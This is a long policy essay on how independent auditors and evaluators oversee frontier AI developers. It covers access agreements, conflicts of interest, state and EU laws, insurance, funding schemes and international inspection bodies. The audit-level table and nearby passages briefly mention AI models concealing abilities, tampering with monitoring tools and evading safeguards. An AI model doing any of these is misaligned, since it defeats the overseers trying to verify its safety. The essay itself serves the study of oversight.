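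A rule about the motives for redactions is hard to enforce because nearly all evidence about training is confidential. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing record could almost always give an acceptable reason. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction protects readers more than the rule does, because no one has to prove why OpenAI requested the redaction.

Apollo has less protection when it never receives the evidence. It can tell readers which questions it could not answer, but it can't tell them what an unseen file contains or whether OpenAI had a good reason to withhold it. The Hugging Face investigators dealt with a similar problem by measuring how many messages they could trace to an agent. Apollo might similarly ask for a complete list of training checkpoints or internal tests, even if OpenAI withheld some of the contents.

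### What employees can tell an evaluator

Employees often know about problems that no one has tested for. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees.

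That answer helps when an evaluator already knows whom to ask for, but it does little for an employee who wants to report something without the company's knowledge. OpenAI would know who the employee was before any substantive conversation began, and many people with a serious complaint would probably stay silent.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 people worked on a training run and five of them knew about a serious problem. If OpenAI picked 20 of the 200 at random and approved them to talk to the evaluators, the chance of including at least one of the five would be about 41 per cent. The chance might be higher if OpenAI picked the people closest to the work, and lower if it picked loyal managers. If all 200 could talk to the evaluators in private, the evaluators would learn of the problem as long as one of the five was willing to tell them.

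Anthropic's invitation to share information is better, but it doesn't itself protect people from retaliation. Boeing's authorised staff could talk to the aviation regulator and still feared retaliation, because Boeing employed them. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help with this fear at either company.

Apollo also faces limits on how it can use what employees say at OpenAI. It can publish information from these conversations only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or passing on a rumour. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

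A refusal would be some evidence that a fact is damaging, but perhaps not much. Suppose that a fifth of the facts Apollo asks about would damage OpenAI, and that OpenAI refuses to confirm 90 per cent of the damaging ones and 30 per cent of the rest for ordinary reasons of secrecy. After a refusal, readers should raise their estimate of the chance that the fact is damaging from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. If OpenAI instead refused 60 per cent of the harmless requests, the figure would be only 27 per cent. A company that refuses more harmless requests therefore makes it harder to tell when a refusal hides something damaging. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI refused.

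### Payment, hiring and takeovers

In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to offer all outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and never to make it depend on the results. Some assessors declined, and METR takes no fees. Evaluators can therefore assess OpenAI's models without taking its money, but those without other funding may have little choice but to accept it.

A company can also offer a reviewer much more than a fee. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it believed it could be more valuable as an independent company. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire means to stay independent. But its owners now know what OpenAI might pay for it, and no limit on evaluation fees would remove that influence.

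OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off rules usually prevent reviewers from taking a job with a company soon after reviewing it. To deal with a case like Goodfire's, they would also have to prevent the company from buying the reviewing organization. Such rules burden evaluators who leave small nonprofits, because few other employers need their skills.

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an evaluator's team. (The magazine disclosed in the article that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI has to be able to keep out someone who might steal its secrets, but the same power would let it exclude a researcher who had criticised the company. OpenAI could give the evaluator's management written reasons for each rejection, and management could then disclose how often OpenAI had rejected someone.

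### The critics and OpenAI's reply

The main complaint about OpenAI's programme is that it falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read messages on Slack, where OpenAI's employees talk to one another. She argued that someone who can talk only to approved colleagues and can't use Slack is hardly like an employee.

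OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluation. It said it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators and to use what it learned to help establish best practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the evaluators had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a pilot, but it does not explain why the agreements fell short of the promise. Altman had set his own standard by comparing evaluators to employees, Anthropic had given METR access close to that standard a month earlier, and METR had published a detailed proposal. OpenAI could have said that it considered full access too dangerous. That would have been easier to defend, because an evaluator who can search every internal message is a much greater security risk than one who can see only the records of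 a single training run.

Mowshowitz makes the fairest assessment. He welcomes the agreements because the groups are credible and OpenAI signed voluntarily, but says they do not meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not the September pledge, which suggested to him that the company was retreating from the stronger promise. If OpenAI widens access after the pilots end, his suspicion will prove wrong.

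Anthropic's arrangement has drawn criticism too. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Another practitioner quoted there, John Strand, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because six people can find serious problems in the areas they have time to examine and still miss others elsewhere.

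### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. It reasons that a big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators need people inside to notice dangerous behaviour in time. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank supervision has also run into difficulties even with examiners inside the banks.

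Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had teams assigned to the largest banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim reported that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. Employees were also reluctant to contradict their superiors, and efforts to reach internal agreement weakened their warnings. One person told Beim they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

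These supervisors did not depend on the banks for their salaries, and the law entitled them to see the banks' records. The deference Beim described therefore developed without two of the pressures an AI evaluator may face. METR, for example, needs Anthropic's consent to be in the building. Beim's evidence came from interviews after a disaster, when people may have been quick to find fault. Even so, it is a good reason to doubt that employee-like access alone will keep an evaluator independent.

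Rotation is the usual remedy. The best evidence for it comes from smaller American banks, which federal and state supervisors examine in turn on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the ratings both gave the same banks and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The banks did not choose who examined them next, so weaker banks picking more lenient supervisors cannot explain the difference.

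The study found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Their leniency seemed to come from giving more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources. The study also compared two institutions, not individual examiners with different lengths of time at one bank, so it gives more support to alternating METR with a different organisation than to replacing METR's six people with six of their colleagues. A government institute might be a good alternate, because it would not need a developer's goodwill in the same way.

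Rotation can also destroy knowledge. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office, known as the London Whale case. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that the New York Fed had identified risks in that office and planned to examine it, but never did. A 2011 reorganisation had changed much of the supervisory team, which lost knowledge about the office. A team of AI evaluators could lose knowledge in the same way if its members need months to understand a company's systems. Overlapping terms would help. For example, two of METR's six people could leave at a time.

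The London Whale is also relevant to Krell's objection about numbers. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan at the time, more than ten times as many people as METR's team at Anthropic, and they did not prevent the loss either. A larger team at Anthropic could read more, but the bank's experience suggests it would also need a good way to decide which part of the company to look at first.

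A bank regulator can order a bank to change its conduct but normally keeps examiners' ratings and reports secret, whereas METR can publish its findings but cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Publication gives outsiders a chance to notice if the evaluators become too friendly with the company. That was difficult at the New York Fed, where even Beim's report was at first confidential. But Anthropic can ignore a warning from METR if it is willing to accept the bad publicity.

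Even the power to give orders works only if regulators use it in time. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough to make it fix them. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed.

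## Laws and proposals on who appoints, pays and accredits AI auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators voluntarily, but a law could require them to. The European Union, Illinois and California have passed laws on outside review of AI, and six American companies made a voluntary promise about it at the White House in September 2026. Under all these arrangements, however, the developer normally chooses and pays its own reviewer.

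| Rule | Who must have a review | Who chooses and pays | Who sees the result | What officials can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers that sign the code, for their most capable models, with exceptions | The developer; the EU's AI Office can also appoint experts | The AI Office | Sale or use of a model in the EU |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | State officials, and the public in redacted form | Nothing, though they can seek fines |
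| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | A developer that wants an audit | The developer | Nothing, though they can strike off an auditor |
| White House Accord | The six signatories | The developer | No outsider has a right to it | Nothing |

### Europe's code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, but the Act does not require them to use outside evaluators. That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as one way of complying. Companies may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, and show that they comply by other means.

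Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if it judges the model to be at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also skip the test if it has made a reasonable effort to find a qualified evaluator and failed, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

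The exception for similar models avoids unnecessary work on minor variants. But the developer decides whether the models are similar, and an outside test should catch the error of wrongly believing that a new model is much like an old one. The exception for failed searches makes sense because evaluators are scarce, but it also weakens their bargaining position. A developer that offers poor access or an impossible deadline may find no evaluator willing to accept, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether the developer had made a reasonable effort.

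Under the code, an independent evaluator must not depend on the developer for its finances, operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. This seems to exclude a small firm that earns most of its income from one AI company.

European officials also have powers that their American counterparts lack. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, when the developer's documents don't settle whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including source code. The Commission can then make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. They are much better suited to dangerous products than to dangerous training runs, because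 a training run could cause harm before there is anything to recall.

### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require an annual outside audit, under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations (National Law Review, *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Developers could not easily avoid the law by leaving the state, because California and New York have similar laws. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

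From 2028, the auditor will check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. The framework must cover certain topics, including the risks of using a model inside the company, but the developer decides what counts as too dangerous. A company with a vague framework may therefore pass the audit more easily than one that makes precise promises.

TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. TechNet has an interest in lighter rules, but the weakness is real. Vague criteria also make it easier for auditors to favour the client without noticing, as Moore and colleagues found with accountants. The solution is to write clearer criteria before 2028, because without audits, developers would make the same subjective judgements about themselves.

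Legal summaries of the Illinois law differ on who will see the full audit. National Law Review says that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full report, while the public will get a redacted summary. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* says that the officials and the public will both get a summarised and redacted report. If Hunton is right, officials will be unable to tell whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid a failure.

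The law does not let anyone halt a training run or a release. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* puts the maximum penalty at $3 million per violation. That is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the leading developers. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, was satisfied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the audits. They may be able to check paperwork, but few accountants have the skills to test whether a frontier model can evade its safeguards.

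### Registered auditors in California

Two Californian laws signed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry cannot be expected to evaluate itself, but the laws still allow developers to do so.

The California law AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work or take on a case if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company. A reasonable fee from the audited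 company does not, by itself, count as a conflict of interest.

The legislature weakened one of these rules before passing the law. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and then immediately apply to the company.

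The auditor gives the report to the company, which need not publish it. The report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. These disclosures will help the company's directors, or a court that later obtains the report, but they will not warn the public.

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation. A state agency will award this status to auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires them to have no operational or management dependence on the company they assess. This wording is close to the European code's but leaves out financial dependence. These organisations may charge the company market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

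The bill changed a great deal before it passed. A 2025 version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* would have had applicants audit their own independence from industry. Certification would also have given developers considerable protection against lawsuits. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a June 2026 draft would have set up a seven-member commission with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI. The final law has no commission. Engineers from competing AI companies will instead advise the agency, without a vote, in working groups that also include AI safety experts.

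The remaining incentive to hire a verifier is weak. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning is unclear. A careful developer might want an audit for that reason, but a careless one might avoid it so that its failings aren't documented.

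On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to move faster and to consult national experts on stronger measures, including placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. The agency's recommendations were due by 16 November. Such a switch would be the first real power in California to stop a model, but it would work only if someone outside the company knew when to use it.

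### The White House Accord and OpenAI's two boards

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and independent board committees. Trump described it as a voluntary agreement to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Each company picks its own auditor, and nobody can take a company to court for breaking its promise.

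The board committee is the accord's main internal safeguard, but "independent" on a company board usually means only that a director does not work for the company or have substantial business with it. Such directors can stand up to the chief executive, but they still have a duty to the company and usually want it to succeed, so they are not independent of the developer in the way a regulator would be.

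OpenAI's structure shows how hard it is to separate a company's overseers from the company itself. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can require extra safeguards or halt a model's release. On paper, the committee has stronger powers than any auditor has under the Illinois or California laws.

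But when OpenAI reorganised, the boards of the Foundation and the company were almost identical. Of the Foundation's eight directors, only the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to raise the number of such directors to at least two. Even then, six of the eight could serve on both boards if the Foundation's board stayed the same size. A director might approve a release plan at a company meeting and then consider, as a member of the nonprofit's board, whether to stop it. Recusal would not help much, because it would leave too few people to decide.

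The agreement with California tries to solve this by requiring the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. This is sensible but hard to enforce, because a director who gives in to commercial pressure can nearly always describe the decision as good for the mission. The chair's right to attend the company's board meetings is more useful, because it gives at least one person outside that board access to the same information.

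Even two entirely separate boards would not remove the conflict, because the Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company in the reorganisation, a stake then worth around $130 billion. If its committee stopped an important release, the Foundation's wealth would probably fall. OpenAI could make the committee more independent by filling it with people who sit on neither board and giving them a budget that does not depend on the share price, but the Foundation would still appoint them.

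### How deep should an audit go?

A rule that requires an audit achieves little unless it also specifies how thorough the audit must be. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the first attempt at a common standard for evaluators. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Under the standard, evaluators should also choose their own methods rather than only check the developer's preferred ones. Evaluators can cite AEF-1 when a developer offers worse terms, but an evaluator that needs the work can still accept them.

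Brundage and colleagues went further in January 2026 and proposed four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed models; abilities that take skill to draw out |
| 2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
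| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1 the auditor tests one system, sees a limited set of documents and takes much of what the company says on trust. At level 2 the auditor also interviews staff and reruns some of the company's own tests. At level 3 the auditor can examine any system or decision, and level 4 adds surprise inspections and several audit teams chosen independently of one another. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes level 3 as very difficult at the time of writing and level 4 as infeasible.

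By this measure, the Hugging Face investigation was shorter than a basic audit, although it looked at some unusually sensitive evidence. METR's work at Anthropic has some features of level 3, such as the freedom to follow up any risk, but METR cannot see the models' architecture. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not whether the company passed, so a thorough audit could still find that a developer's safeguards were terrible.

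The paper also warns that an auditor may examine a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier system elsewhere. The unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was such a system.

The payment rules get stricter at higher levels. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay, and an oversight body must receive the unredacted report and be able to inspect the audit itself. At levels 1 and 2, the developer may still pay, so the audits available soonest have the weakest protection against a financial conflict of interest. The paper acknowledges this problem and calls for progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026.

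It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. That board inspects the work of firms that audit American public companies, and those companies fund it through a compulsory fee. An AI company could not punish a similarly funded body by taking its business elsewhere.

### Experts who own shares in developers

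Even an auditor that takes no fee may employ people who would lose money from a bad report. Suppose a former employee of a developer still owns shares in it worth $2 million and would earn $50,000 for helping with an audit. If a damaging report cut the developer's value by 5 per cent, the former employee would lose $100,000, twice what they earned from the audit. A rule that payment must not depend on the findings would not remove this incentive.

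Brundage and colleagues propose a ban for lead auditors that covers only shares they own directly, and leave indirect holdings for later work. Auditors can probably ignore most of these. Someone who has $200,000 in an index fund with 2 per cent of its money in the developer would lose only $200 if the developer's value fell by 5 per cent.

The rest of the team would only have to disclose their shares. This offers limited protection, because the lead auditor may not know enough to notice if a specialist plays down a finding, and readers would not know how much to discount the work. It would be safer to let team members with shares explain the company's systems and suggest tests, while people without shares run the tests and interpret the results.

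Assigning experts who own shares in one AI developer to audit other companies would not fully remove the conflict of interest, because a shareholder in OpenAI might gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. Requiring experts to sell their shares before they join an audit would address the conflict more directly, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. If the developer offered to buy them back, it would decide how much money its future auditor received.

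### Licensed verifiers

The most influential proposal for private oversight comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their system of "regulatory markets", a government would set a required level of safety and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The government would not need to write detailed technical rules, and the regulators would compete to find better ways of measuring and reducing risk.

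Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned a version of this idea into model legislation and sponsored SB 813. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot in Connecticut that allows up to five verification organisations, whose approval would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make review compulsory for the largest developers, unlike California's law. They would have to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal officials, but the developer would typically still choose and pay the verifier.

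Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that this would repeat the mistakes of the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The agencies had government approval, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. An agency that refused the business would have lost customers immediately.

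The same arithmetic could apply to AI. Suppose a developer pays a verifier $5 million a year, and the verifier would lose $50 million if its licence were revoked. Refusing to certify a weak developer means losing the fee, so the verifier makes more money by certifying it unless doing so carries more than a 10 per cent chance of losing the licence. Serious accidents are rare and hard to blame on one audit, so the chance may well be lower. A government might also be reluctant to close one of its few verifiers. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business.

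Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. It would end competition for clients, but verifiers could still compete for a better score from the government, which could give more cases to those that found the most planted weaknesses or whose results held up best in a second check. The Gujarat trial similarly combined random assignment with bonuses for accuracy. Such a scheme would work only for the parts of an audit that someone can score, and the government could not use it to identify which verifier was best at foreseeing a disaster that had never happened.

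Licensing keeps out unqualified auditors and lets officials punish proven misconduct, but it does not remove the financial conflict that arises when developers choose and pay their auditors. Under a compulsory scheme, auditors would have less trouble getting access to evidence, because they could refuse to certify a company that withheld it, provided that competing auditors also refused.

### Compulsory insurance

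AI Frontiers argues for making developers buy liability insurance instead. The developer would still choose the insurer and pay the premium, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay for the damage. It would therefore have a reason to inspect the developer carefully and charge more for risky behaviour. A rating agency or verifier that gives a lenient verdict usually risks only its reputation.

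This should work well for moderate losses that happen fairly often, such as data leaks or faulty code. Insurers could learn from past claims and adjust their prices. It works much less well for catastrophes, because no insurer can pay for all the damage.

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year. If the developer's insurance policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million a year. Now suppose that inspections costing $3 million a year would halve the risk. They would save society an expected $50 million a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for them. A larger policy would give the insurer more reason to reduce the risk, but only up to the amount it could pay before going bankrupt.

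The insurer would also have trouble setting the price. With no record of such disasters, one expert might put the annual chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. The expected annual payout on the same policy would be $10 million by the first estimate and $100,000 by the second. A cautious insurer would either refuse to offer cover or charge more than many developers could afford. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from policies, which suggests that some would rather not set a price at all.

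A cautious insurer might also lose business to one that asked fewer questions. The careless insurer could collect premiums for years before a disaster, and its managers might have left by then. Several developers could suffer the same failure at once, for example if their models shared a flaw, so an insurer could not rely on spreading its risk across the industry. American nuclear operators cover very large accident losses partly by sharing the cost, but there are far more reactors to share it than there are frontier AI companies.

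Insurance also depends on strong liability law. Insurers pay only what a developer owes, so if a state required insurance but shielded certified developers from lawsuits, the shield would weaken the requirement by giving insurers less reason to inspect those developers. Even with strong liability, compensation is of limited use if the harm is large enough.

Compulsory insurance weakens the link between lenient reviews and higher profits, while licensing leaves that link largely intact. Insurance does not guarantee access, although an insurer can refuse cover until it gets what it needs. The public also has to rely on the insurer's judgement of losses that fall mostly on other people. For such losses, insurance might be better as an addition to public inspection than as a replacement.

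### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors so that developers and reviewers had no direct deal. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million for each of the leading companies in 2025. The fund would also rotate assessors after a set period so that none grew too close to one company.

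If the estimates from Brundage and colleagues are roughly right, the lower figure would pay for about ten level 2 audits, and lack of money would be less of an obstacle than lack of access or qualified staff. But the formula is flawed because companies that own data centres have much higher capital spending than companies that rent computing power, so a developer that rents could train equally dangerous models and pay far less. It would be fairer to charge for the computing power used in training, whoever owns the machines.

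Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany's technical inspection associations. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and many other products. The industry set up an effective inspector for itself, but boiler owners had a stronger reason than AI developers to want strict inspections. A boiler explosion wrecks its owner's factory, whereas much of the harm from an AI system could fall on strangers.

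The fund's independence would depend on who ran it. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to manage it, with advice from industry and civil society, but suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could provide the initial money and bring the founding members together. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from threatening to withdraw their money, but if contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked an assessor could threaten to stop paying. That would be less effective than threatening to withhold the assessor's fee directly, because the fund could spread the loss across its work, but losing a contributor would still harm a fund that had only a few large ones.

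Of the private schemes, a levy-backed fund does the most to separate the reviewer's income from the developer's approval. It does not by itself give the reviewer access, as METR's unpaid work shows. A fund would need a law requiring developers to admit the assessors it chose. Otherwise, even excellent reviews might cover only what the companies were willing to show.

### Government examiners

A government can remove more of these dependencies than any private scheme can, because it can demand access, choose the examiner, pay with public money and stop the activity. Even some developers now want the government to make the final decision. In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed compulsory tests of powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared the system to aircraft regulation and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the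 release of models that failed.

His proposal would leave much of the testing to qualified third parties. Under a framework that Anthropic published with it, developers would hire an independent evaluator and show it their unredacted risk report. The evaluator would then publish a review, including its view of whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. These are good terms, better than most evaluators have had, but the developer would still do the hiring. Aviation has a similar problem as a model, since the 737 MAX was approved under a system in which the government had the final say but relied on Boeing's employees for much of the evidence.

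Public examiners can also depend financially on the firms they examine. The US Office of Thrift Supervision got its funding from fees paid by the savings banks it supervised, and banks could switch to it from other regulators by changing their legal form. Countrywide, a giant mortgage lender, did so in 2007. A Senate investigation later found that one bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue, about the share at which accountants start to worry about relying on a single client. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency after the crisis. A government AI examiner would be safer from such pressure if its budget came from taxes or a fixed levy and developers had no rival regulator to choose.

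Staffing is a harder problem. Governments struggle to match the salaries of frontier AI companies, so their examiners may be less expert than the people they question, or may hope to work for those companies later. Private specialists could supply the missing expertise if the government assigned them and saw their full reports. This would keep much of the private schemes' expertise without letting the developer choose who examines its models.

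Government review also makes examiners dependent on politicians instead of companies. Scholl points out that vaccines have become a political issue despite the evidence that they are safe, and AI tests are unlikely to fare better. A minister who wants investment or fears falling behind another country may press an examiner to approve a doubtful training run. Giving the head of the agency a fixed term and requiring the agency to publish its advice would make such pressure easier to see, though secrecy rules could limit what it published.

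The government may also want to use the dangerous model itself. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An examiner from another part of the government might be independent of those companies but still face pressure not to delay a system the armed forces wanted.

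## International inspection governed by the inspected states, and proposals for AI

A national examiner gives little protection to people in other countries, who could suffer from a dangerous training run but have no say in its approval. Many proposals for AI therefore start from two international bodies that already inspect hazardous technology inside their member states, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both employ professional inspectors, but the states they inspect also govern them and vote on how to respond to the inspectors' findings.

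### The nuclear inspectors and their board

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its statute forbids its staff from taking instructions from any government. But the director general, who heads the staff, answers to a Board of Governors made up of member states. The Board also appoints the director general, with the approval of the full membership.

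The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 member states. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten IAEA members most advanced in nuclear technology, so in practice the leading nuclear states never have to stand for election. If any of eight regions has no state among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced state in that region. The General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a vote, elects another 22.

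The states that negotiated this arrangement in 1956 knew it favoured the powerful. Mayhew (2026) records in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* that Burma warned of a "monopoly" and that India's delegate feared a new colonial situation. Belgium, then one of the main producers of nuclear raw material, replied that there would be no agency without the producers. Developers could make the same argument for seats on an AI body.

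The Board's composition has been hard to change. In 1999 the General Conference approved expanding the Board to 43 seats, but according to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*, too few member states have accepted the amendment for it to take effect. An AI body that reserved seats for today's leading states might find it just as hard to take them back.

Each Board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of those voting. The statute has no recusal rule, so a Board member under investigation can vote on its own case. Its single vote out of 35 rarely changes the result, but its allies' votes might.

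States can also influence an inspection before any vote, because they approve the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget and can refuse individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The director general condemned the decision but acknowledged that Iran's inspection agreement allowed it. OpenAI's right to approve members of an evaluator's team creates the same problem.

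### From a finding to the Security Council

When inspectors find that a state has broken its obligations, the director general passes their report to the Board. Under the statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, but it has no deadline for doing so.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its obligations by not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites, but it took almost 15 months to refer the case. It repeatedly put off the referral to give Iran time to cooperate, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the four countries that proposed the referral, published by the UK government. There was a case for waiting, since a referral could have made Iran less willing to admit inspectors. But by September 2026 Iran was blocking all inspection on the ground.

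The Board finally referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Murphy thought the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China are allies of Iran and can veto resolutions.

The states that wanted the referral had interests of their own. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the Board's finding in June 2025, and the United States soon joined in. While the agency was still asking to visit the bombed sites, the United States co-sponsored the referral resolution, which Iran called political.

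That does not discredit the original finding, which was based on years of work by the secretariat. Keeping the inspectors separate from the Board lets outsiders compare the inspectors' findings with the Board's response. If the Board had investigated Iran itself, Iran's complaint would be much harder to answer.

The referral did not restore the agency's access. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had not visited any other facility by mid-November. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material.

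### Lighter inspection for nuclear-armed states

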